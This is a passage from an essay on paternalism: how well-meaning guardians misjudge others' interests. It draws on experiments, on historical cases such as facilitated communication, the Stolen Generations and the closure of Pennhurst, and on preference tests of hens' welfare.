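The simplest way to help an ignorant ward is to inform him. When Grossmann's participants could tell a stranger the odds, about 80% did. Some participants could also impose an option on the stranger. Of these, 24% of those who kept the odds secret imposed one (13 of 54), compared with 6% of those who shared them (15 of 236). Grossmann estimates that about 3% of participants kept the stranger ignorant and then used his ignorance to justify taking over. It is doubtful whether this small minority counts as benevolent.

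### Low estimates of other people's minds

Guardians also restrict people they believe cannot manage on their own. *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself* (Schroeder, Waytz and Epley, 2017) reports nine experiments on how people choose between help that restricts the recipient, such as food parcels or a ban on fattening meals, and help that leaves the recipient a choice, such as cash or calorie labels. The researchers expected people to prefer restrictive help for anyone who seemed to have poor self-control and judgment.

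In one experiment, 202 Americans read statistics about a people called the Nians. The name was invented, but the statistics came from Kenya. Participants saw the same facts worded either negatively (14% of Nians are illiterate) or positively (86% are literate). Those who saw the positive wording thought the Nians far more capable, and gave relatively more of a 25-cent bonus to a charity that hands out cash than to one that mostly supplies goods. The effect on donations was small, about three cents. Describing the Nians as desperately poor made participants give more in total but did not change the kind of help they chose.

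The researchers then asked 518 visitors to a Chicago museum to vote on which of two charities should receive $1,000. The cash charity won 46% of the votes among visitors who heard a recording that described the recipients as smart and ambitious, and 37.5% among those who heard one that described them as often illiterate and resigned. The recordings may also have suggested different needs, since entrepreneurs need capital and starving people need food. The experiment with the Nians is therefore a cleaner test.

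In four other experiments, participants decided whether a restrictive policy or a freer one would work better for themselves and for other people. The policies covered topics such as diet, debt, vaccination and mobile phones in meetings. The table gives the average number of restrictive policies they chose.

| Participants | Number of policies | For themselves | For another adult | For a child of about twelve |
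|---|---|---|---|---|
| 162 US adults | 5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | |
| 98 US adults | 5 | 1.6 | 2.6 | |
| 288 employees of large organisations | 6 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 150 University of Chicago students | 7 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

In every group, participants thought restriction suited other adults better than it suited themselves, and they rated themselves as more capable than those adults. But these ratings clearly explained the difference in only two of the four experiments, so people must have other reasons. Some may value their own freedom more than a stranger's.

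Some of these participants were probably wrong about how they compared with other people. They may have underrated others, overrated themselves, or both, and Schroeder and colleagues accept that their experiments don't show whether people support too much restriction or too little. Another of the nine experiments suggests that self-flattery is part of the explanation. The researchers surveyed some people just before Thanksgiving and others just after it, when many Americans have overeaten. The second group rated their own self-control and judgment lower, and thought restrictive measures such as smaller restaurant portions would work better on themselves (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 3.5 in the first group).

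A low estimate of someone's abilities can also persist after the evidence for it is gone. In the last experiment, 210 people read about two refugee families in similar need. An aid agency had given cash to one and bought food and shelter for the other. Participants rated the family that received goods as less capable. This was reasonable because they had also read that agency staff had assessed each family and decided what would help it most. But a new carer who sees colleagues cutting up a resident's food and choosing his clothes may draw the same conclusion even if nobody has ever assessed him. She will then cut up his food too, giving the next carer another reason to think he can't do it himself.

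### Illness and disability seen from outside

Many guardians have to judge what is good for people whose circumstances they have never experienced. For *The Disability Paradox* (1999), the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outsiders would have expected them to be unhappy. Those doing well tended to talk about a balance between body, mind and spirit, and their relationships with other people.

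Doctors often share the outsiders' view. Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed 714 practising US physicians for *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (2021), and 82% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than nondisabled people. This doesn't necessarily contradict Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews, because nearly half of their interviewees with more severe disabilities did not describe their lives as good, and a group can have mostly good lives while still doing worse on average than another group. But a doctor can do harm if she applies the average to an individual patient and offers less treatment because she thinks that patient's life is less worth saving.

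Peter Ubel, a physician and behavioural scientist, suggests that healthy people overestimate the misery of illness partly because they imagine the shock of becoming ill and forget that people get used to things. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis, Ubel and colleagues compared 49 patients on dialysis for kidney failure with 49 healthy people. Everyone carried a small computer for a week and recorded their mood whenever it beeped. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were in worse moods, but the healthy people predicted that they would be much less happy on dialysis. With samples this small, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it would probably have detected one as large as the healthy people expected.

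A sceptic can reply that patients use the scale differently, so a man on dialysis who calls his life "good" may mean that it is good for someone on dialysis. People certainly do this to some extent. In *What Is Perfect Health to an 85-Year-Old?* (2005), Ubel and colleagues found that older people rated their own health lower when the top of the scale was perfect health for a twenty-year-old than when it was perfect health for someone their own age.

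This reply is weaker against the dialysis study, because someone reporting how he feels at this moment has less need to compare himself with other patients than someone summing up his whole life. He might still have forgotten what a really good mood was like, so the study doesn't entirely rule out that patients use the scale differently. That difference probably explains part of the gap between patients and outsiders, and real adaptation much of the rest.

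A patient whose mood recovers completely may still have lost something. Ubel and his colleagues have also studied people with colostomies, who pass waste into a bag through an opening in the abdomen. These patients report being about as happy as other people, yet many say they would give up some of their remaining years to be rid of the bag. A guardian who learns that her ward will adapt has learned about his future moods, but whether anything else matters depends on what makes a life go well.

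Outsiders can partly correct this error. In *Disability and Sunshine* (2005), Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson asked healthy people to think about how their own feelings about upsetting events had changed over time. The participants then gave higher estimates of the quality of life of people with paraplegia. Asking people to think about the many parts of life that paraplegia does not affect did not raise their estimates.

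### Imagining and asking

Parents, teachers and nurses are often told to put themselves in the other person's place. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested this advice in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They asked some participants to take another person's perspective before judging, for example, whether a smile was genuine, whether someone was lying, or which activities a spouse would enjoy. Most people expected this to make them more accurate. The researchers found no consistent evidence that it did. Overall, it made people slightly less accurate and sometimes more confident. Participants who took the other person's perspective did rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no better.

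In the last experiment, people predicted their partner's opinions better if they had first talked to the partner about the questions, understandably, since the partner had more or less told them the answers. But many guardians imagine what others think instead of asking them, and these results suggest that imagining is a poor substitute.

In *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, Schwitzgebel (2025) explains why imagining yourself in someone else's place often fails. Suppose you love cherry pie and are planning a party for a friend who hates it. If you ask what you would want in his place, you will serve him cherry pie. Imagining that you had his tastes too would help, but you would already have to know them, and then you could just give him what he likes. The exercise gets harder the more the other person differs from you, because you have to decide which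 of your own beliefs, desires and habits to change. When the difference is very large, there may be no right answer; Schwitzgebel doubts that there is any fact about what treat you would want if you were a prize-winning show poodle.

He contrasts this with an approach he finds in Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. Mengzi thought that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, without first imagining being the child. In this approach, a person starts with someone she already cares about, notices that a more distant person is similar in the ways that matter, and wants the same good things for both. For example, a woman who wants her father to have company at lunch might come to want it for the old man at the next table too.

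This approach avoids the cherry pie problem only if the two people are alike. Schwitzgebel gives the example of someone who reasons that other four-year-old girls will love a board game because his little sister does, and he admits that such inferences are risky. The old man at the next table may prefer to eat alone, though he probably has more in common with her father than with her. A fifty-year-old guardian guessing what a ninety-year-old woman would enjoy might do better to think of other ninety-year-old women she has known well than to imagine being ninety herself.

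Schwitzgebel knows of no direct test of whether people come to care more by taking another's perspective or by extending their concern from near to far, but he reports some suggestive figures. He and his collaborators showed people ninety arguments for giving to charity and then let them donate up to $10. Eight of the arguments asked readers to take another perspective, and these raised slightly less than the rest ($3.29 on average, against $3.43). Six extended concern from near to far, for instance by asking what readers would pay to save their own child's sight, and these raised more ($3.86, against $3.38). The researchers picked out those six only after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence. The figures also don't show whether the recipients needed what they got.

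### What more goodwill would cure

A king whom Mengzi advised once saw a frightened ox being led to slaughter and ordered his servants to spare it. The ritual had to go ahead, so he had them kill a sheep instead. He felt for the ox because he could see it, but not for the sheep, which he couldn't. More and wider goodwill would cure this kind of failure. It would also help in a care home where a resident is in pain because nobody has thought to check on him, or where the staff haven't bothered to tell him something that would help him make a decision.

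More goodwill would do little to stop people from projecting their own ideals onto others. The generous participants in Cologne removed the least patient option as often as everyone else, and a patient person who cared more about strangers would have had more reason to save them from what she saw as a mistake. Goodwill would also do little to correct a low estimate of someone's abilities. Greater need made people give more to the Nians, but it didn't make them trust the Nians with cash. Sympathy might even make it harder to foresee how people will adapt, if those most upset by the thought of paralysis are also the least able to imagine ordinary life in a wheelchair. That is a guess, since none of these studies tested it.

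These mistakes are false beliefs, so a guardian needs better information to correct them. She can get it by asking the ward, by talking to people who live with the same condition, or by letting him try something she thinks he can't do. Goodwill helps if it makes her willing to seek this information, but it hinders her if she assumes that loving him means she already understands him. She also has to act on what she learns. Some of Grossmann's participants knew what the stranger would have wanted but gave him the other option.

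## What harm has been done by protectors who meant well?

In the experiments on paternalism, a participant who misjudged a stranger usually cost the stranger a few euros. Doctors, teachers, officials and parents have made similar mistakes with far more at stake. Doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia. Helpers wrongly believed they were passing on the words of people who could not speak. Australian officials took Aboriginal children from their families, and American parents opposed closing an institution where their disabled children lived. Most of these people said they were trying to help those in their care, and many clearly were.

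### Surgery on newborns

Premature babies sometimes need an operation to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel beside the heart that normally shuts soon after birth. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from the 1980s in which 77% of newborns having this operation received only a muscle relaxant, either alone or with nitrous oxide (laughing gas), a weak anaesthetic. Muscle relaxants paralyse a patient without relieving pain. A paralysed baby can't cry or pull away, so the people operating on her can't see the usual signs of pain.

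For decades, doctors believed that newborns could not feel pain. They also feared the drugs used to relieve it. *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses of newborn* (1988) attributes the widespread use of light anaesthesia to concern about side effects. *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, notes that many doctors in the 1980s cited the dangers of opiates rather than evidence that newborns were insensitive. The belief and the fear probably reinforced each other, because an anaesthetist who thinks a baby barely feels surgery has no reason to take the risks he would accept to relieve agony.

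K. J. S. Anand and his colleagues tested the practice in randomised trials. In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), sixteen premature babies having the ductus operation all received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight of them also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The eight without fentanyl had raised stress hormones for up to 24 hours, needed more help from a ventilator afterwards and had more complications. Their 1988 trial compared 36 newborns having other operations, with and without the anaesthetic gas halothane, and again the lightly anaesthetised babies had the larger stress response. The Harvard Crimson later reported that Anand and Paul Hickey had reduced complications and deaths among infants having heart surgery by giving them high doses of another opioid, sufentanil.

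Doctors had withheld the drugs to keep babies safe, but the babies who received them did better, so the doctors were wrong about how to achieve their own aim. This holds whether or not newborns feel pain. Stress hormones don't prove that they do, because a body might react to a wound without anyone feeling it. *New techniques, new challenges* concedes that nobody can know exactly how an infant experiences pain, so doctors have to extrapolate from older patients. If newborns do feel pain, as doctors now accept, the doctors who withheld the drugs had also left a very large interest out of their decision.

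The harm is hard to quantify. Infants had major surgery with minimal anaesthesia for many years, and trials of 16 and 36 babies are too small to show how many deaths better anaesthesia would have prevented. Doctors were also slow to change after the trials. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, credits the change partly to Jill Lawson, who made the practice public after her premature son Jeffrey had heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died.

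### Facilitated communication

Unlike the doctors, who credited newborns with too little, the sincere helpers who used facilitated communication credited people with too much. In this method, a facilitator supports the hand, wrist or elbow of someone who can't speak while that person points to letters on a keyboard. Douglas Biklen, a professor at Syracuse University, saw the method in Melbourne and promoted it in the United States from about 1990. He argued that many autistic people thought to be intellectually disabled had ordinary minds but could not control their bodies. If he was right, their teachers and carers had been underestimating them all their lives.

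Frontline's 1993 documentary *Prisoners of Silence* interviewed staff at the O.D. Heck Center in Schenectady, New York, who had taken up the method with great excitement. Clients who had never spoken were suddenly typing sentences and paragraphs. Jimmy Maruska, who worked there, recalled that people the staff had always treated as low-functioning "were right up there with us". Ray Paglieri, who ran the autism programme, thought he and his colleagues were about to redefine autism.

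*Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, on a website critical of facilitated communication, describes how Paglieri and three colleagues then tested the method, expecting to prove that it worked. They chose twelve clients who could apparently type at least whole words, and nine helpers who firmly believed in the method. Each client was shown a picture of a familiar everyday object and had to type what it was, while a screen hid the picture from the helper. In some trials the helper saw nothing, and in others the helper saw a picture that was either the same as the client's or different. When the pictures differed, the typed word could show whose answer it was. If a client saw a key and his helper saw a cup, "key" must have come from the client and "cup" from the helper.

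In 180 trials, no client clearly named a picture that the helper had not also seen. Many answers correctly named the helper's picture. The helpers were devastated, and there is no sign that any of them had cheated. The usual explanation is that they were making small movements without realising it, as people do when a pointer seems to move by itself at a seance.

Defenders of facilitated communication replied that a formal test makes autistic people anxious and that many have trouble finding a particular word on demand. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, tried to meet these objections. They tested all eleven pupils who used the method at two schools in a Finnish city. A speech therapist whom the children knew ran the sessions at school, accepted approximate descriptions, and asked the helpers to close their eyes instead of using a screen.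 The schools picked the helpers they considered most successful. None of the pairs passed, and the two children who could write short words by themselves both did worse with a helper.

Four of the eleven children sometimes resisted by force, or by spitting and kicking. They may only have been tired, but the adults were treating the typed words as the children's own, which would have made it easy to overlook what the children were actually expressing.

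The best-known harm is false accusation. *Facilitated Communication Under New Scrutiny* (Viadero, 1993) reports that a New York teacher's autistic daughter appeared to type that he had raped her more than 200 times. A family court eventually dismissed the charges. Janyce Boynton, a helper whose typing led to false charges against two parents in 1992, later called the method "a belief system" (Slate, 2015). In Michigan, Julian and Thal Wendrow had encouraged their daughter to use facilitated communication and believed that it helped her. An accusation typed this way put both parents in jail and their two autistic children in foster care, according to Time's *A Controversial Autism Therapy Unravels a Family*. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2008. The couple later settled a lawsuit for $2 million, after a jury had awarded them $3 million, according to Associated Press' *Settlement reached in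 parents' lawsuit*.

Less dramatic harm was probably much more common. Paglieri and his colleagues pointed out that typed messages could determine where a client lived, what medication he took and what he was taught. A helper who unknowingly wrote these messages was making those decisions herself, while everyone believed the client had made them. Children sat in algebra lessons they may not have understood, and presumably missed teaching they could have used.

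By 2018, at least nineteen organisations had warned against facilitated communication, according to Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*. The method still has defenders. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* stresses that the original aim was to withdraw the physical support until the person typed alone. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found both the user's and the helper's style in the typed texts, which counts against the view that the helper alone writes them. But a guardian needs to know whose thoughts the texts express, and the analysis can't show that.

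Newer versions, in which the helper holds up a letter board and prompts the person without touching them, are spreading. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reported in 2026 that more than 100 clinics and schools teach them. A review led by Ralf Schlosser of Northeastern University found 5,856 publications mentioning such methods, none of which had adequately tested who was writing. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal considers the review's criteria too narrow and thinks his own eye-tracking research shows that spellers are expressing their own thoughts. David Amaral, a psychiatry professor in California, suspects that some autistic people benefit, particularly those who go on to spell independently. He thinks testing a large group with hidden messages would be a reasonable way to find them.

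The helpers began with a false belief about their clients' abilities and ended up with false beliefs about what those clients wanted. Their case also complicates the advice that guardians should ask instead of guessing, because these helpers asked constantly and unknowingly answered their own questions. Asking someone what she wants helps only if the answer comes from her. This is easy to check by showing her and the helper different pictures, with a screen between them, and seeing which picture the answer describes.

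### The removal of Aboriginal children

Australian governments gave officials called protectors wide legal powers over Aboriginal people. In Western Australia, a 1905 law made the Chief Protector the legal guardian of every Aboriginal child under sixteen, even if the child's parents were alive. A. O. Neville held the post from 1915. *Amplifying the Voices of Indigenous Elders through Community Arts and Narrative Inquiry* describes his settlement scheme, under which officials separated children of mixed descent from their families, gave them a European education, trained them for domestic and farm work, and then sent them to approved jobs. Supporters expected that the children would stop thinking of themselves as Aboriginal and that white Australians would accept them.

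An Australian national inquiry estimated in its 1997 report, *Bringing Them Home*, that between one in ten and three in ten Indigenous children were forcibly removed from their families and communities between 1910 and 1970. The range is wide because records were poor, but even the lower figure means that a very large number of families were affected. Australians call the people removed the Stolen Generations. *The Daalbirrwirr Gamambigu (Safe Children) Model* lists physical, sexual and emotional maltreatment among the consequences the inquiry recorded.

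Later surveys have found lasting disadvantage among people affected by removal. *Collaborative Social-Epidemiology* cites a 2018 government study that linked removal to worse health, social and economic outcomes. Its own analysis found that Aboriginal teenagers in the state of Victoria were less likely to be doing well if their families had a history of removal. *‘Doing culture’ in contemporary south-eastern Australia* reports that 37% of Indigenous adults in Victoria are survivors of removal or their descendants, and that people affected by removal fare considerably worse on average than other Indigenous Victorians.

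These comparisons can't prove how much of the difference was caused by removal, since some of the families may already have been in more trouble than their neighbours. But the maltreatment was a harm regardless of the comparisons, and so was a child's grief at losing her mother. The damage may be continuing. *Ngulluk Moort, Ngulluk Boodja, Ngulluk Wirin (our family, our country, our spirit)* notes that Aboriginal children now enter care outside the family at just over ten times the rate of other Australian children, and that researchers largely attribute the inequality to trauma passed down in families who had earlier lost children.

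Australians still disagree about what the officials who took Aboriginal children were trying to do. The case for misplaced benevolence rests partly on a 1918 Northern Territory ordinance that let the Chief Protector take custody of an Aboriginal person whenever he thought it "necessary or desirable" in that person's own interests. The historian Keith Windschuttle has argued that officials took far fewer children than the inquiry estimated, mostly for ordinary welfare reasons such as neglect. *How can our children learn from us about our way of life*, a study of residential schools in India, also accepts that governments in Australia and Canada meant to give children better education and opportunities, although it puts the word "paternalistic" in quotation marks.

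Others attribute the removals to racism. The inquiry concluded that they amounted to genocide because they aimed to make Aboriginal people disappear as a distinct group. Neville's remarks at a government conference in 1937 strongly support this view. He looked forward to a time when Australians would "forget that there ever were any Aborigines in Australia". The political scientist Robert Manne has pointed to official plans from the same period to "breed out" Aboriginal ancestry through marriage with white people. A third explanation is that the state acted out of self-interest, since it wanted fewer people to support and the training supplied employers with maids and stockmen.

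How officials chose the children is better evidence of their motives than what they said. An official who cared only about a child's welfare would have asked whether she was hungry, ill or beaten, and would have asked the same about a white child. Neville's scheme selected children by descent, which fits the purpose of absorbing a people far better than that of rescuing children from bad homes. The labour explanation fits the training the children received, but a well-meaning official of the time might also have offered a poor child training for work.

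Racism and benevolence can exist in the same person. A matron might have sincerely wanted the best for a girl and believed, because of her own racism, that the girl would be better off forgetting her language and her mother. She would have misread the girl's interests by treating the loss of her family and people as a gain. Mill's exception for "backward" peoples encouraged this mistake. But some officials cared more about the future of white Australia than about the girl, and their actions were not benevolent errors. No one can say how many removals were of each kind, so the case is much weaker evidence about benevolent guardians than its scale suggests.

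### Closing Pennhurst

Pennhurst was a large state institution in Pennsylvania for people with intellectual disabilities. In 1977 a federal judge, Raymond Broderick, ruled that it could not provide constitutionally adequate care and that its residents should have services in the community instead. When he issued his order the following March, 1,154 people lived there. They had been there for 24 years on average, and about half could barely speak or not speak at all. *The Pennhurst Longitudinal Study* (Conroy and Bradley, 1985) summarizes a five-year study, funded by the US government, of what happened to them.

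In 1980, 83% of families were satisfied with Pennhurst, and 72% said they would be unlikely to agree to their relatives being moved. Three quarters believed their relatives could not learn anything more, and this belief was as common among families of the most able residents as among families of the least able. Many also thought a move would be dangerous. Among 415 residents for whom researchers could compare families' and staff members' views of medical needs, families said that 112 would not survive without 24-hour medical care, while staff said this of eight.

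Conroy and Bradley suspect that doctors had told these parents, decades earlier, that their children would never learn and would always need medical care. If so, the parents were following the best advice they had. Their motives were not entirely selfless, since on average they also expected a move to make their own social lives, jobs and holidays slightly worse, but their fears for their relatives were serious.

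The residents who left moved to small houses and flats, most of them shared by three people. About six months after each move, the researchers interviewed the family again. Among 134 families, strong opposition had fallen from 55% to 4%, and strong support had risen from 19% to 66%. The families had been especially bad at predicting happiness. Of the 101 families with answers from both interviews, 60 had expected their relative to become less happy. After the move, 43 of those 60 thought their relative had become happier, and four thought their relative had become less happy.

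A change of mind like this is weaker evidence than it looks. The families had been satisfied with Pennhurst and were now about equally satisfied with the new homes, so some of them may have approved of whatever arrangement their relative was in. *Parent attitudes about residential placement before and after deinstitutionalisation* reviews other studies and finds a similar pattern, with parents very satisfied with the institution before the move and even more satisfied with the community afterwards. Worried parents may also have wanted to believe that a decision they could not prevent had turned out well.

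Evidence about the residents themselves is therefore more useful. Staff rated residents' everyday skills, such as dressing and eating, on a scale from 0 to 128. Conroy and Bradley matched 191 people who moved with 191 similar people who stayed. In a separate part of the study, an interviewer asked a smaller group of residents how they felt about their lives. People with intellectual disabilities often say yes to whatever they are asked, so the researchers asked the important questions in more than one way and counted only consistent answers.

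| | Movers, before | Movers, after | Stayers, before | Stayers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill score (191 pairs) | 54.8 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Satisfied with where they live (30 movers, 26 stayers) | 40% | 73% | 42% | 35% |
| Usually happy (same people) | 67% | 67% | 50% | 58% |

The people who moved gained skills and liked their new homes much better. They were no more likely than before to say that they were usually happy. Their families may have overestimated how much happier they had become, or the question may have been too vague to detect the improvement. Difficult behaviour did not change either. The interviews covered only people who could talk, and the interviewed movers and stayers were not matched, so comparing their answers is less reliable than comparing the skill scores.

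The study was not a true experiment, because the judge did not choose at random who would leave Pennhurst first. Those who had moved by 1984 were slightly younger and more capable than the original population. Still, these same people had gained almost nothing while at Pennhurst and improved after they left, which is difficult to explain by selection. The gains levelled off after about a year.

Other closures went less well. *Longitudinal study on the adaptive and challenging behaviors of deinstitutionalized adults* (2002) followed 148 people who left state institutions in Minnesota. Everyday skills declined among those who moved to one type of community facility and stayed the same among those who moved to homes funded in another way. Conroy and Bradley had themselves warned that it would be "extremely hazardous" to assume that a system unlike Pennsylvania's would produce the same results.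 So parents elsewhere who feared a move were not necessarily wrong.

The Pennhurst families and the people who moved their relatives into small homes all wanted the residents to be safe, healthy and content. The families' mistakes were mainly about how to achieve this. They overestimated medical dangers and underestimated what the new homes could provide. Many also misjudged their relatives' abilities, and so gave too little weight to the chance of learning something new. If the families had prevailed, these mistakes could have deprived residents of years of better life. The mistakes did not cause all of Pennhurst's problems, which included overcrowding and a chronic shortage of staff. Some of the families' worries were also reasonable. Before and after the move, they doubted that funding for small homes would last, and nobody could guarantee that it would.

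### What these cases can prove

A protector's statement that she means well is weak evidence that she does, because a selfish or hostile person has every reason to say the same. Neville's job title, "Protector", is weak evidence too. How people act when the facts may contradict their beliefs is better evidence. Paglieri had thought facilitated communication was a breakthrough, yet he helped design a test that could refute it and put his name to the result. It is hard to doubt his sincerity, or that of the helpers who took part. Cases like theirs establish the weak claim that a benevolent guardian can do serious harm by misunderstanding a ward.

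These cases can't establish how often well-meaning protectors cause harm. People remember them because they went badly, whereas good decisions, such as parents rightly insisting on a vaccination, don't lead to national inquiries. The four disasters could come from forty decisions or forty million. Counting only known disasters could also make guardians look better than they are, since many mistakes go unnoticed. Without Anand's trials, doctors might have gone on thinking that lightly anaesthetised babies did as well as could be expected.

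More stories would not show how often guardians err. Landesman and Butterfield report that witnesses on one side of the debate about institutions described wonderful progress in small homes and shameful conditions in large ones, while witnesses on the other side described people neglected or abused after leaving. These stories could all be true. Saloviita and colleagues saw a similar difficulty in research on isolated cases, so they tested every regular user they could find in one city. To estimate how often guardians err, a researcher would likewise have to choose a group of guardians before knowing how their decisions turned out. The Pennhurst study came close, because the researchers surveyed families before the moves and so counted those who predicted correctly as well as those who did not. But the study covered one institution, and the researchers mainly tested the families' predictions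 against the families' own later opinions.

The cases also don't show that a guardian should always hold back. Holding back would have spared Aboriginal families a great deal of suffering. But the doctors who operated on newborns went wrong by withholding a drug, and a baby who needs heart surgery can't be left untreated. At Pennhurst, the families wanted to leave things as they were, but a judge overruled them, and their relatives gained new skills as a result.

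## Can humans tell what is good for animals and other unfamiliar minds?

In 1964 the campaigner Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, an account of factory farming that outraged the British public. The government responded by appointing a committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell. Its 1965 report strongly criticized battery cages, the small wire cages in which many egg-laying hens spent their lives. The committee also opposed cage floors made of fine hexagonal netting (ordinary chicken wire), which it thought hens found uncomfortable to stand on, and recommended a heavier mesh.

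In *The preference of domestic hens for different types of battery cage floor* (Hughes and Black, 1973), hens given a choice preferred fine hexagonal mesh to coarser mesh and to steel sheet. A likely reason is that fine mesh supports a hen's foot at more points. Someone who imagines standing barefoot on thin wire expects it to cut into her soles, but a hen is much lighter and has long toes that spread across several strands.

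At least one campaigner against cages later accepted the correction. Mrs Druce, who had bought battery hens to study and show to the public, testified in court that people used to think chicken wire was particularly uncomfortable (McSpotlight, 1995). She said research had since shown that the newer oblong mesh was far worse for hens' feet.

The committee's mistake was mainly about means, since it rightly thought the birds' comfort mattered but misjudged which floor was comfortable. According to the government's reply in Hansard (1966), the committee had made clear that its standards rested on its own judgment of the animals' interests, without supporting scientific findings, and might soon need revision. The government took this as a reason not to impose detailed housing standards, since farmers might have to spend a great deal on changes that turned out to be wrong.

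In *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology*, Brambell (1967) called it "absolute nonsense" to argue that people need scientific proof of suffering before they interfere. He pointed out that nobody waits for a measurement before helping a suffering child. We judge other people's suffering by analogy with our own, he argued, and we have to judge an animal's in the same way, from its cries, behaviour and health. He also rejected the objective measure farmers favoured, egg production, as proof that a hen isn't suffering. An active person forced to sit still for months may put on weight, but she wouldn't take that as proof that she was content.

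The committee was wrong about chicken wire because it reasoned by analogy, but later research supported its main judgment that life in a battery cage is bad for hens. Waiting for proof would also have harmed the hens, because they would have stayed in cages in the meantime.

### How to ask a hen

When the animal welfare scientist Christine Nicol began her doctorate on battery hens, activists assumed that cramped cages harmed the birds, while producers argued that well-fed hens had probably adapted to them. In *The Gordon Memorial Lecture*, Nicol (2023) describes how she confined hens for a month or two and then released them, after which they moved about and stretched far more than usual. Their desire to move seems to have built up during confinement, much as hunger builds up without food, which is evidence against the idea that they had adapted.

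Researchers can also test what a hen prefers by offering her a choice, which does not require them to imagine being a hen. In a typical preference test, she can enter either of two places, and the researcher records which one she enters or how long she stays there. The researcher then repeats the test with the places swapped, because a hen that always turns left would otherwise seem to prefer whatever was on the left.

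Preference tests are useful only if animals choose consistently. Nicol and her colleagues offered hens pairs drawn from three environments, with different arrangements for foraging, perching and nesting. Hens tended to choose the same member of a pair at least five times out of six, which a bird choosing at random would do about 22% of the time. Hens that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C more often than expected by chance. But different hens preferred different environments, so someone who knew exactly what most hens like would still sometimes be wrong about a particular hen.

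A simple choice shows which option a hen prefers but not how strongly she prefers it. To measure that, researchers make her work for the option, for example by adding weight to a door she must push open, and see when she gives up. Food is a useful benchmark because it clearly matters to her. Jonathan Cooper and Michael Appleby found that shortly before laying an egg, hens worked at least as hard to reach a nest, which battery cages lack, as they did to reach food after four hours without eating.

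Marian Dawkins, who supervised Nicol's early work, measured strength in a different way, by making hens give up one thing they liked to get another. For Dawkins (1978), in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, the two things were space and flooring. Hens preferred a large cage to a small one, and a grass floor to a wire one. When they had to choose between a small cage with grass and a larger one with wire, they entered the small one. If the values of floor and space simply add up, then for these hens:

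value of grass − value of wire > value of the large cage − value of the small cage

Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, found that hens seeking litter, the loose material in which they scratch and bathe, entered cages where they could hardly turn around. A person who pictured herself in a cage would probably ask for more room before a better floor. Dawkins had concluded in 1978 that farmers might be able to improve hens' housing considerably even where they could not add much space.

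People might also misjudge what hens want from a perch by assuming that they want something round to grip. Nicol describes an experiment by Schrader and Müller in which hens preferred standing on a high grid, which they could not wrap their feet around, to gripping a low perch.

### What a choice leaves out

Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, found that hens showed no preference between a battery cage and a large indoor pen when they could move freely between them. When she offered a cage and an outdoor run, the hens clearly preferred the run, but their previous living conditions strongly influenced their choices. Hens that had lived outside preferred the run consistently and by a wide margin, while battery hens preferred it only after they had become familiar with it.

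An experimenter who had tested battery hens only on their first day could have concluded that they liked their cages. Preferences that adapt to limited options are a problem with people too, but a woman in a care home can at least say that she is nervous about going out. With hens, the best remedy is to let them experience both the cage and the alternative for long enough to know them, and then test their preferences again.

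Preference tests also rank only the options on offer. In a 1973 test, hens preferred fine wire to coarse wire, but hens prefer litter to wire, so even the floor they chose was a poor one. A hen who squeezes into a tiny cage to reach litter may only want to scratch in it for ten minutes, so her choice doesn't show that she wants to live there.

Health raises a harder problem, because an animal can't take account of consequences it doesn't foresee. Hens like to perch, but LayWel's *Advantages and disadvantages of different housing systems* lists bumblefoot, a painful swelling of the foot pad, as a risk wherever there are perches and as rare in conventional cages, which have none. Many hens in every system break the keel, or breastbone, and those outside cages can also crash into things. Nicol adds that hens in cage-free systems have suffered pecking injuries and high mortality. These problems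 are slowly diminishing as farmers gain experience and change how they breed, rear and house the birds.

A hen who flies up to a perch risks breaking a bone, but she isn't accepting that risk, because she doesn't know about it. The farmer or vet does, and can act on that knowledge without overruling her, by improving the perch's design and keeping it clean. The risk doesn't mean that hens are better off in cages. LayWel considers their welfare in conventional cages severely compromised.

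Nicol calls a hen's preference a gold standard for assessing welfare because ultimately "only a hen can tell us what really matters". There is good evidence that these preferences are a guide to hens' present experience. Hens in the environments they prefer are calmer when people handle them, preen more and show fewer signs of stress. A newer measure is optimism, since some scientists expect animals that are doing well to be more likely to treat ambiguous signals as promising. Nicol and her colleagues found that some hens were consistently more optimistic than others, but this had little to do with whether they were living in their preferred environment.

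### Owners who love their dogs

Many pet owners miss serious problems in their animals, even though they seem much better placed than poultry farmers to notice them. They live with their animals, watch them every day and usually have no financial reason to misunderstand them.

Pugs, bulldogs and other flat-faced dogs often have narrow or obstructed airways, and some struggle to breathe even at rest. In a study at a veterinary hospital in England, Rowena Packer and colleagues (2012) identified 31 dogs with this condition, and 58% of their owners said that their dog had no breathing problem. Many had noticed the noisy, laboured breathing but seem to have regarded it as normal for the breed.

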